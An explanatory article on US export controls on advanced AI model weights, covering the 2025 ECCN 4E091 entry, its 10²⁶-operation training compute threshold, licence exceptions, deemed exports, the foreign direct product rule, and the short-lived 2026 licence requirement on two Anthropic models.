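# Export controls on advanced AI model weights: classifications, thresholds, appeals and equal treatment

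## Model weights and the basics of export control

Export controls on AI model weights are legal limits on sending the learned parameters of a trained AI model to another country or giving them to a foreign national. The United States has attempted such controls in two ways. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items, added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its control list. It never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026. In June 2026, while the entry was still on the list, the Commerce Department wrote to one company, the AI developer Anthropic, and required licences for two of its models. It withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

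The practical record is therefore short, and much of the argument is about how such a control would work if a government kept it in force. That depends on some technical facts about weights and on export rules that are much older than modern AI.

### What weights are

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long series of mathematical operations. The developer first designs the operations and their arrangement, known as the architecture, and writes them as code. At that point the outputs are largely meaningless, as BIS explains in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created the January 2025 entry and is usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The developer then trains the model by feeding in large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the weights, which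 are the numbers that make some operations count for more than others.

A toy model with two inputs might compute y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The formula is the architecture, and training sets the weights, w₁ and w₂. Anyone who has the formula and both weights can calculate the model's output for any input. The same is true of a frontier model, although it has billions of weights and a much longer formula.

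A copied weights file gives away the whole model. According to a footnote in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, weights and architecture together are the entire working system. The architecture is rarely much of a secret, because developers often document it publicly, and according to BIS a rival may find it far easier to reverse-engineer than to train new weights. Someone who copies the finished weights doesn't need the training data or methods used to build the model, only enough computing power to run it.

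Most users of advanced models never hold the weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them on servers it owns or rents. Users send inputs and receive outputs through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. This arrangement is called hosted access, and it allows the developer to watch for misuse and cut off customers.

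*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes what changes when a developer lets the public download a model's weights. Holders can fine-tune the model, or train it further on data they choose, and can remove its safeguards in the process. They can run it on their own machines, which helps a hospital keep its records confidential but also makes abuse harder to detect. They can also pass it on to others. The French company Mistral AI gave up any means of recalling copies of its Mixtral 8x7b model when it released the model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control.

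Even on hosted models, users sometimes get around the safeguards with carefully built prompts ("jailbreaks"), and some developers allow fine-tuning through an API. But a developer can respond to a jailbreak only when the model runs on its own servers.

### How US export control works

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the act authorises the President to regulate exports, chiefly through the Commerce Department. It has two aims that can conflict: to restrict items that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential" of other countries to the detriment of US security, and to preserve American leadership in science and technology. BIS writes and administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

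An exporter first determines whether an item is "subject to the EAR", meaning within BIS's jurisdiction. According to BIS's *Part 734*, the exporter has no obligations under these rules if neither the item nor the activity is subject to them. The EAR cover all items in the United States, including goods in transit, and US-origin items anywhere in the world, wording that already appeared in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Items subject to the EAR* (2001). They also cover some foreign-made goods, if the goods contain more than a minimal share of controlled American content or a manufacturer produced them with specified American technology. Purely civilian items are covered too. The EAR exclude items that another agency controls exclusively, such as the arms on the State Department's list, and software or technology that is already "published", meaning available to the public with no restriction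 on further distribution.

Only some exports under BIS's jurisdiction need a licence, which is BIS's permission for particular exports. To find out whether one is needed, the exporter checks the control list. Each entry has a five-character code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, an entry for advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment. In 4E091, the 2025 entry for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items without an entry are classed as EAR99 and can go to most places without a licence.

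Each entry also lists one or more reasons for control, such as regional stability, and BIS sorts countries into groups. The reason and the country group together determine whether an export to a given country needs a licence. D:5, the group that matters most for AI, consists of the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

A second set of requirements, in part 744 of the EAR, depends on who will receive the item and how they will use it. These can require a licence even when the destination alone would not. Some cover parties named on BIS's Entity List. Others, called catch-all controls, apply when the exporter knows the item is intended for a prohibited use. BIS stressed these controls in a May 2025 policy statement on chips for training AI models, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

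A licence exception is a standing permission to export items that would otherwise need a licence, without an individual application, if the exporter meets set conditions. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created one for advanced chips going to companies based and headquartered in a group of low-risk destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. The buyer had to certify, among other things, that it would not pass the chips to firms from outside the group without BIS's authorisation.

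If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence, and officials review the application from a stated starting point. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to show why they should grant it, and in practice this can come close to a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials start without favouring either outcome.

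Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons. If exporting a model's weights to Brazil requires a licence, a laboratory in California also needs one to give a Brazilian engineer on a work visa access to the file, even if the file stays in the laboratory.

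BIS can also impose a licence requirement more quickly by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which confidentially notifies it that specified exports now need a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public notice or comment period. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before Commerce sent one to Anthropic. Unlike a control list entry, which applies to every exporter whose product matches a published description, a letter applies only to the company that receives it, and competitors may not know it exists.

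### One chip, three buyers

Export controls now routinely cover advanced data-centre chips. ECCN 3A090 classifies them using total processing performance (TPP), which is essentially the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Paragraph 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more whose performance is high enough relative to their area. This chip is therefore a 3A090.a item, and how the rules treat its export depends on the buyer.

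A German company buying for its own use needs no licence under the rules in force since 19 November 2026, unless its parent company has its headquarters in China. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the licence requirement extends to such subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A licence is also needed if the seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre that rents out computing power to Chinese companies on a large scale. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, or roughly 2,400 chips of this type.

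A Malaysian buyer needs a licence because BIS now considers Malaysia and four other countries to pose a high risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports.

An exporter must apply for a licence to sell to a buyer in China. Until January 2026, such applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips to case-by-case review, under conditions listed in the Federal Register. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States, so an exporter that has sold 100,000 at home can send at most 50,000. Production for China may not take factory capacity away from American customers, and the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users. An applicant who cannot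 show that all these conditions are met should expect a refusal.

Export controls suit chips because officials can count them, and a chip shipped from Texas to Munich leaves Texas. Sending a model weights file to Munich creates a copy there while the sender keeps the original.

### The case for controlling weights

In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS argued for controlling model weights because of what advanced models might help an adversary do. It cited an assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, support powerful offensive cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. BIS also worried that a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply protocols and troubleshooting advice that would let people without expert training produce chemical or biological weapons at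 low cost.

BIS also reasoned that once a thief has the weights, copies can be sent anywhere instantly, so every additional storage site adds risk, even in an allied country with good export controls of its own. Although thieves will not apply for licences, a licence requirement can limit how many foreign sites lawfully hold the weights and oblige those sites to guard them well. It also gives officials and developers time to learn what each generation of models can do before the weights spread.

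The reasoning about copies is sound as far as it goes, but the reasoning about harm was still a forecast in January 2025. BIS relied on assessments of potential harm, and six months earlier NTIA had judged the evidence insufficient to settle whether restrictions on open-weight models were warranted. The two arguments also fit together awkwardly, because loss of control is most complete when anyone can download the weights, yet BIS exempted open-weight models from the licence requirement.

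The usual objection is that the control would hurt American developers first and then allies. BIS partly agreed, conceding in the same rule that US companies may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well and that foreign firms may find valuable uses that American ones miss. It therefore kept the control narrow, with exceptions for low-risk recipients and no new restriction on hosted access. Industry and US partners and allies still protested, according to Morrison Foerster, and the Trump administration said that the rule had "stifled American innovation". The rule also capped chip exports country by country, so the protests are poor evidence of the harm the weight control alone would have done, and BIS never enforced that control long enough for anyone to measure it.

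Rozenshtein identifies a problem that is specific to weights. Leading AI companies employ many researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and the deemed-export rule would apply to them even if every copy of the weights stayed in the United States. A strict control could shut out some of the people best placed to fix a dangerous model, and would make foreign talent harder to recruit over time. For a policy that aims to preserve American leadership, this is a more serious problem than the paperwork.

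### Timeline

- **January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, creating ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models.
- **May 2025:** BIS announces on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, that it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it, an announcement that GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) later examined.
- **12 June 2026:** The Commerce Department sends Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring licences for its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models.
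- **30 June 2026:** The Commerce Department withdraws the requirement.
- **19 November 2026:** A new BIS rule takes effect, formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule and removing ECCN 4E091.

The November 2026 rule uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier US documents used "Artificial Intelligence". President Trump ordered the change on 29 September 2026 (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and a footnote in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the new term simply replaces the old one. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

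## ECCN 4E091: what the 2025 classification covered and required

### An earlier entry for AI software

BIS put a piece of AI software on its control list five years before it listed any model weights. It used the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items that warrant control but have no entry yet, such as emerging technologies. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created the series. The Y stands for the letter marking an item's type, so 0D521 holds software and 0E521 holds technology. The Commerce Department can add an item if it finds that the item may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or that foreign policy reasons justify a control, but the Defense and State Departments must agree.

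A listing lasts one year. BIS can renew it twice, for a year each time, provided the US government has proposed the same control to the relevant multilateral body. That body is often the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which the United States and other governments agree on common lists of military and dual-use items. Renewal beyond three years requires a determination by the Under Secretary who heads BIS. If a listing expires before BIS moves the item to a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99.

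The AI software entry dates from January 2020. In BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the item is software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used on images, to analyse geospatial imagery. The software also had to do four specific things:

- give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative samples;
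- even out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the positive samples;
- train the network on the samples;
- use the trained network to find the object in new imagery by matching rotational patterns.

The entry did not cover a product that lacked even one of these features. Exporters needed a licence to send software with all of them to any country except Canada, and officials decided applications case by case. The entry covered the training tool but not a trained network on its own, if only because a weights file has no graphical interface.

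The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, but the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had little time for the proposal in 2021. BIS therefore renewed the entry twice. The second renewal, in BIS's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), ran to 6 January 2023. The official table of these items, BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, gives the same date for the software's change to EAR99 and lists no later renewal, so the control appears to have lapsed. The table still included the software two years later, but it also included an epoxy resin whose date had passed in 2016, so being listed does not seem to mean that an item is still controlled.

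ECCN 4E091 went much further. It had no expiry date and applied to every country, including Canada. BIS defined the controlled weights by the amount of computation used to train the model, regardless of what the model could do.

### Parameters and operations

The new entry took legal effect on 13 January 2025, but BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. It wanted them to have time to study the rule and comment on it, and ECRA calls for transparent and predictable export rules. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so it never had to resolve several unclear points in the text.

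The entry's heading reads "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations.'" Parameters are any values a model learns in training, including weights and biases (constants the model adds to its weighted sums). Operations are the mathematical operations used in the main training run (pre-training) and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and curate the data. BIS used the number of operations as a stand-in for a model's performance.

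A technical note shows how to count training operations, using the example of a single-layer model with no biases. The layer connects I inputs to O outputs, so the model has N = I × O weights. To process one item of data, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Training therefore takes 6N operations per item of data, or 6ND for D items.

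The same formula gives a rough count for a large language model that uses all its weights on every token (a short piece of text). With a trillion weights (N = 10¹²), such a model reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens, since 6 × 10¹² × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶. Later training counts toward the same total, so a model that used 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations in pre-training and then 3 × 10²⁴ in fine-tuning would cross the threshold during fine-tuning.

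BIS also anticipated that developers might use one model to write training data for another, passing on some of the first model's ability with relatively little computation. If more than ten per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent on training it as well. Suppose a teacher model with unpublished weights took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and another 10²⁴ to generate unpublished data, and that this data accounted for a fifth of the training of a student model that itself took 3 × 10²⁵. The student's total is 1.11 × 10²⁶, so 4E091 covers the student even though it does not cover the teacher. Developers could not count any operation twice, and if several models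 with unpublished weights had supplied the data, they added only the training operations of the largest.

The entry excluded published weights and the weights of closed models that had taken less training than needed to match the best published model. To find out whether a model qualified for the second exclusion, a developer could rely on BIS guidance, rely on any technical opinions issued by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to classify the model.

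### Licences and the favoured countries

A company needed a licence to send covered weights to any country. The requirement applied to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, such as a sale between two Indian companies. The stated reason for control was regional stability. A separate anti-terrorism control applied to Iran, Syria and North Korea.

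BIS applied the requirement worldwide because Chinese companies had reportedly used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and weights are much easier to move than chips. BIS also saw the weight control as completing the chip controls. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips over several months, so a hostile government that can't get enough chips could only get such a model by obtaining weights someone else has trained. BIS did not control the weights of smaller models because they were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered equivalents.

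How strictly the requirement would bite depended on a list of favoured countries:

- **Europe:** Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan
- **North America:** Canada and the United States

The United States is on its own list because several provisions depend on whether a company has its headquarters in a listed country. BIS chose places whose governments had acted to prevent diversion of advanced technology and whose companies it expected to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. It did not explain its decisions country by country. The list includes only ten of the European Union's 27 members and omits Poland, Israel, Singapore and India.

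For companies that did need to apply, the rule contains three different accounts of how officials would decide. In the preamble, the explanatory part of the rule, BIS first wrote that every application for covered weights would face a presumption of denial. A page later it wrote that applications for the favoured countries would have a presumption of approval, and all others a presumption of denial. The regulation itself contains only a presumption of denial, for recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent company outside the favoured countries.

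For a Brazilian company in Brazil, all three accounts lead to a presumption of denial. They differ when a company operates outside the country where it is headquartered. The Dublin office of a Chinese company would face a presumption of denial under the regulation, whereas the second passage in the preamble would favour approval because the weights would go to Ireland. The regulation is the binding text, so the location of the headquarters should have decided the outcome. In practice, the presumption of approval would rarely have applied, since most exports that could benefit from it also qualified for an exception and needed no application.

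BIS based the presumption of denial on the harm a single failure could cause. It argued that a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could keep the model's full capabilities permanently. This argument supports close scrutiny of each recipient. It is a weaker reason to presume denial for a well-guarded company in Warsaw or Singapore, because the quality of a company's security does not depend on where it is headquartered.

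### The exception and its security conditions

Covered weights qualified for only one licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). Whether a company could use it depended on where the recipient was located and where the recipient and its ultimate parent were headquartered.

| Headquarters of recipient and parent | Location of recipient abroad | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured country | Favoured country | No licence; security conditions arguably apply |
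| Favoured country | Any other country, except Macau and those under a US arms embargo | No licence if the storage site meets the security conditions |
| Favoured country | Macau or a country under a US arms embargo | Licence needed |
| Any other country | Anywhere | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

The security conditions come from a longer set that BIS wrote for foreign data centres seeking approval to receive large numbers of chips. Their deadline was 15 January 2026, eight months after the deadline for the rest of the rule. A site had to meet FedRAMP High, the federal government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, along with nine additional controls. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system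 with a 15-minute response time.

Anyone with unescorted access had to pass vetting. The operator had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of a country under a US arms embargo, and look further into those who had worked for companies based in such a country. It also had to have a programme for detecting insider threats.

The operator also had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave access to them. An interface fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering queries or fine-tuning.

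Almost any useful connection is that fast. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. Copying it over six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, requires roughly 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home broadband. In effect, BIS required operators to put a restricted gateway in front of the weights and to prevent engineers from opening general-purpose connections to the machines that held them.

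These conditions are demanding, but the exception gave BIS little information about where the weights went. For large chip orders, the exporter had to send BIS a certificate from the buyer before the first shipment, but BIS required no such certificate for weights. Although a company had to keep records of its exports under the exception, it could copy a covered model to an eligible site without telling BIS. That fits poorly with the argument that every additional storage site adds risk.

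### A US company's data centres in Ireland and the Gulf

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model is well ahead of the best published one. The developer wants to copy the weights to a data centre it owns near Dublin. The copy is an export, even though the developer is sending the file to itself, and the worldwide licence requirement applies. But Ireland is on the favoured list and the developer has its headquarters in the United States, so the exception covers the copy and the developer does not have to apply for a licence.

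It is less clear whether the Irish site had to meet the security conditions. BIS linked them to destinations with a heightened risk of diversion when it described its overall approach, and its rules for approved data centres imposed them on stored weights only outside the favoured countries. But the exception's clause on weights applies the conditions to storage in any country. A careful developer would have followed that clause and made the site meet the conditions by January 2026.

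If the data centre is in the United Arab Emirates, the developer still needs no licence, although the country is not on the favoured list. BIS let companies from favoured countries take weights to their own operations almost anywhere, and the UAE is not under a US arms embargo. The security conditions clearly apply here, and if the site fails them, the developer has to apply for a licence. Under the regulation, an American company's application would not face a presumption of denial, but under the preamble it would, because of the destination.

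The result also changes if an Emirati partner receives the weights, because its headquarters are outside the favoured countries. Under both texts, giving it a copy requires a licence and faces a presumption of denial. The developer could rent space in the partner's building without losing the exception, since the clause on weights requires a secure facility but has no ownership requirement. But the developer would have to prevent the partner's staff from accessing the weights.

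Getting chips could well have been the larger obstacle. The same rule had an exception for small orders, which allowed one buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or about 5,400 chips rated at 4,992 TPP each. To get more than that in the Emirates, the developer needed a licence or approval for its data centre.

### A foreign employee in California

Suppose an American AI company wants to give one of its engineers, a Brazilian working in California on a visa, access to the weights of a covered model. Giving access would be a deemed export to Brazil, for which 4E091 would ordinarily require a licence. But BIS exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a favoured country. The United States is one of those countries, so the employer needs no licence.

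The exemption does not depend on the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen in the same job could also have the weights without a licence, although the company could not have sent the file to China without one. An Iranian citizen would probably still need a licence, because the exemption lifts only the regional stability requirement, not the anti-terrorism control.

The exemption depends on the employer and the type of job. If the Brazilian engineer worked for an Indian company's branch office in California, the company would need a licence. A subsidiary with its own headquarters in California would apparently qualify despite its Indian parent, since the regulation requires either a headquarters or an ultimate parent in a favoured country, not both. An American company might still need a licence to share the weights with a visiting academic or a short-term contractor. In the preamble,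 BIS described the exemption as covering "persons employed by" the qualifying companies, but the regulation uses the narrower phrase, which is defined elsewhere in the EAR.

The exemption addresses much of Rozenshtein's concern that a weight control would keep foreign researchers out of American laboratories, and a listing can include such a provision from the start. The exemption also relies on each company to guard against its own insiders, because the vetting conditions applied to foreign storage sites and not to offices in the United States.

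### A foreign company that trains on US chips

BIS used a foreign direct product rule to bring under US jurisdiction models that were neither in the United States nor of US origin, such as a French model trained in France. This type of rule extends export controls to certain things that foreigners make with American technology or equipment. BIS argued that a dangerous model carries the same risk wherever it is trained, and that many foreign developers depended on chips made with US technology.

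An advanced chip made in Taiwan is subject to the EAR if its manufacturer used specified American technology or software. The rule for weights then treats a data centre full of such chips as a "plant" and the chips and servers as its "major components". If such a plant outside the United States produces weights that meet the description in 4E091, those weights are also subject to the EAR. The rule still covers the weights after fine-tuning or quantisation (storing them less precisely to shrink the model), so a developer cannot avoid it by finishing the work on other hardware.

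If a company in Paris trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on such chips in France, for example, the weights are subject to the EAR as soon as they meet the description. The company needs no licence to keep and use them in its own French data centre, because nothing has been exported or transferred. Under the exception, it can copy them to its own site in Singapore if the site meets the security conditions. To sell a copy to a bank in São Paulo, it needs a US licence and should expect a refusal. It can also publish the weights for anyone to download, after which the entry no longer covers them.

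An Indian company that trains the same model in Bangalore faces tighter limits, because its headquarters are outside the favoured countries. It too can use the weights where they are, but it needs a licence to copy them to its own data centre in Germany, and its application would face a presumption of denial. An American company could send the same kind of file to Germany without applying. The Indian company also needs a licence to give the weights to another Indian company.

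The product rule therefore gave the United States authority over a foreign company's dealings with its own customers and even its own branches. To enforce the rule, BIS would have had to learn that a company in Bangalore had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and later copied the weights, but the rule didn't require anyone to report either event. The product rule also didn't cover a developer that trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction. BIS considered training on this scale impossible without advanced chips and found that many foreign developers were using ones made with US technology, so the rule would have covered fewer developers as other suppliers became able to make comparable chips.

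### Cloud providers with foreign customers

The Indian company might instead rent computing power from an American cloud provider and train its model in Virginia. The provider would not commit a violation by training the model, and it could give the finished weights to the company's US subsidiary without exporting them. The company could then use the model in Virginia, but if the subsidiary sent the weights to Bangalore, that would be an export requiring a licence, which officials would presumptively refuse.

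BIS addressed this situation with a new "red flag", a warning sign in its guidance to exporters on knowing their customers. It applied to any provider that helped train a covered model for a company with a headquarters or ultimate parent outside the favoured countries. BIS said the provider should ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer that it must get one before exporting. BIS warned that if the weights were exported without a licence, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation.

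A provider would have little trouble spotting a training run of this size. A chip with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second might average 40 per cent of that in practice, so 100,000 such chips would need about 93 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Finding out what the customer plans to do with the weights is harder. The red flag calls for the provider to ask but sets no standard for checking the answer, and a customer who splits the work between two providers may not look to either like the developer of a covered model.

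Providers that wanted BIS approval to build large data centres abroad had to accept a much stricter condition. Without further permission, they could not train a covered model outside the favoured countries, or rent out computing power for training one to a company based outside them. They could let such a company run an existing model, or fine-tune a covered one with up to 25 per cent of the operations in its original training. BIS also applied the condition to the approved provider's parents and subsidiaries. An American provider approved for sites in the Gulf would therefore seem to have needed further permission to train the Indian company's model in Virginia, while a competitor with no foreign data centres would have had only the red flag to consider.

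## Training compute as the threshold

The AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations used to train a model. BIS justified this by calling training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance. It relied on research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the amount of training data and the amount of training compute. BIS found a general consensus that, for a fixed architecture, more compute was associated with better performance, though researchers disagreed about whether extra weights or extra data helped more.

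BIS knew that developers don't keep their architectures fixed. Elsewhere in the rule, it attributed closed models' lead over open ones partly to private algorithms that got more capability from the same computation. It also said it would consider better measures of capability as they became available.

Compute is attractive as a threshold largely for practical reasons. A developer can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, but it sets a compute budget before training starts, so it can usually tell months ahead whether it will need a licence. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, also uses a compute threshold. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, officials reviewing the definition should look for a simple test that lets developers tell before training whether the law will cover them and lets outsiders verify the answer.

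Compute does well on the first of these and fairly well on the second. It does worse on the third, because nobody can work out a model's training compute from its weights file alone. The file's size shows roughly how many weights there are, but not how much data the developer used. An official who doubts a developer's figure needs records from the developer or its cloud provider.

### Two counts for one model

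The formula in BIS's technical note, C = 6ND, is also the usual way to estimate a real model's training compute (C) from the number of its weights (N) and training tokens (D).

Many large models now use a "mixture of experts" architecture, in which only some of the weights are used (or "active") for each token, so N should be the number of active weights. If a model has eight times as many weights as it uses for each token, using the total for N overstates its compute eightfold.

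Vladimir Nesov made two guesses about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models, in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. They put the same family of models on opposite sides of the line:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active weights (N) | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active weight | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens (D) | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
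| Operations (6ND) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Nesov, an informed outsider, revised the guess after Anthropic disclosed information about its training compute in December 2026. The original guess had apparently been wrong by a factor of four, which is enough to move a model from below the licensing threshold to well above it.

The guesses also assumed different arithmetic precision, 8-bit in the earlier one and 16-bit in the revised one. BIS adjusts for bit length when it rates chips in TPP, but not when it counts training operations. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips perform 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. A developer that switches to 8-bit training on those chips can therefore reach 10²⁶ operations in less than a quarter of the time, and BIS would count the two runs as equal.

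### Counting what happens after pre-training

Fine-tuning counts toward the total, so a small amount of extra training could bring a downloaded model under the control. To prevent this, BIS excluded models derived from published ones unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 per cent of a second figure discussed below, whichever was higher. If a published model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, a company could add 2 × 10²⁵ and keep the result outside the entry, even though the total would exceed the threshold. If it added 3 × 10²⁵, the model could lose the exclusion. In the preamble, BIS gave the allowance as 2 × 10²⁵, so a company that added 2.2 × 10²⁵ would have exceeded the preamble's figure but not the regulation's. The regulation's figure would have governed.

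Compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. For a model with N parameters, generating the attempts takes about 2N operations per token, and learning from them takes about 6N more.

Nesov's revised guess is 450 billion active weights and 7.29 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose that figure covers pre-training alone. If the model then generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on all of them, that training adds 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations. The total is 9.99 × 10²⁵, just under the 10²⁶ threshold. Generating the attempts takes another 9 × 10²⁴ operations. If those count too, the total rises to 1.09 × 10²⁶ and 4E091 covers the model.

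BIS's definition counts every step of training but excludes data collection, and having a model write attempts during reinforcement learning is arguably both. The provision on synthetic data would probably settle this example, because more than ten per cent of the operations involve unpublished data from one model, and BIS treated different versions of a model as the same model. If reinforcement learning had made up only nine per cent of the total, it would have been unclear whether the developer had to count the operations used to write the attempts.

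Synthetic data raises a similar problem when it comes from several teacher models. A student model might take eight per cent of its training from each of three closed models. One sentence of BIS's note adds a teacher's operations only if that teacher's data accounts for more than ten per cent, so it would add nothing here. A later sentence covers data from "multiple models", and on one reading it would add the training operations of the largest teacher, because the three together supply 24 per cent. That could more than double the student's total. If the developer bought the data through a rival's API, it may also not know how many operations to add, because the rival has no obligation to reveal how much compute its model took.

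BIS did not count the compute used to run a model. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers can also improve results by using more compute at that stage, for instance by letting a model reason at length before it answers. Training compute and running compute are therefore partly interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a developer can cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of ten by using ten to a hundred times more in training. If the exchange also works in reverse, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match one trained with 10²⁶ by using about three to ten times as much compute on each answer.

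A training compute threshold cannot account for how long a model is run after training, because whoever holds the weights decides that. The chip controls limit running time to some extent by making it harder for a Chinese company, for example, to get the hardware for long runs.

### The floating floor

BIS also let the 10²⁶ threshold rise in effect as published models improved, arguing that nobody planning harm would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. An exporter would identify the most capable published model using a combination of widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that were exempt.

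If matching the best published model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ is exempt even though it is over the basic line, but one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ is not. The floor depends on the compute needed to match the published model, not the compute used to train it. If its developer had used 6 × 10²⁶ operations and wasted half of them, the floor would still be 3 × 10²⁶.

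When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the floor set by published models was probably below that threshold and exempted no additional models. The floor would have started to matter once published models improved enough to raise it above the threshold.

The weakness is that BIS justified the floor by comparing models' capabilities but defined it by comparing training operations. If the developer of the exempt model had private methods three times as efficient as the published ones, its 2 × 10²⁶ operations would be equivalent to 6 × 10²⁶ with the published methods, and its model would be well ahead of the published one. The floor would then exempt the kind of model that BIS wanted to control. Conversely, a developer with less efficient methods might need a licence for a model that is worse than the published one.

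BIS made this more likely by adding that the floor should not fall as algorithms improved. If researchers published a method that matched the same model with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the floor would stay at 3 × 10²⁶. Developers could then use the new method to train closed models with up to six times the compute needed to match the published model, and still be exempt. BIS chose this rule so that a company would not suddenly lose an exemption because someone else had published a better algorithm, but it also made the floor more generous every year.

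### How quickly 10²⁶ goes out of date

Better training methods also weaken the basic compute threshold. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed to match a given model after t years is C₀ ÷ gᵗ, where C₀ is the compute originally used to train it. The result depends heavily on g.

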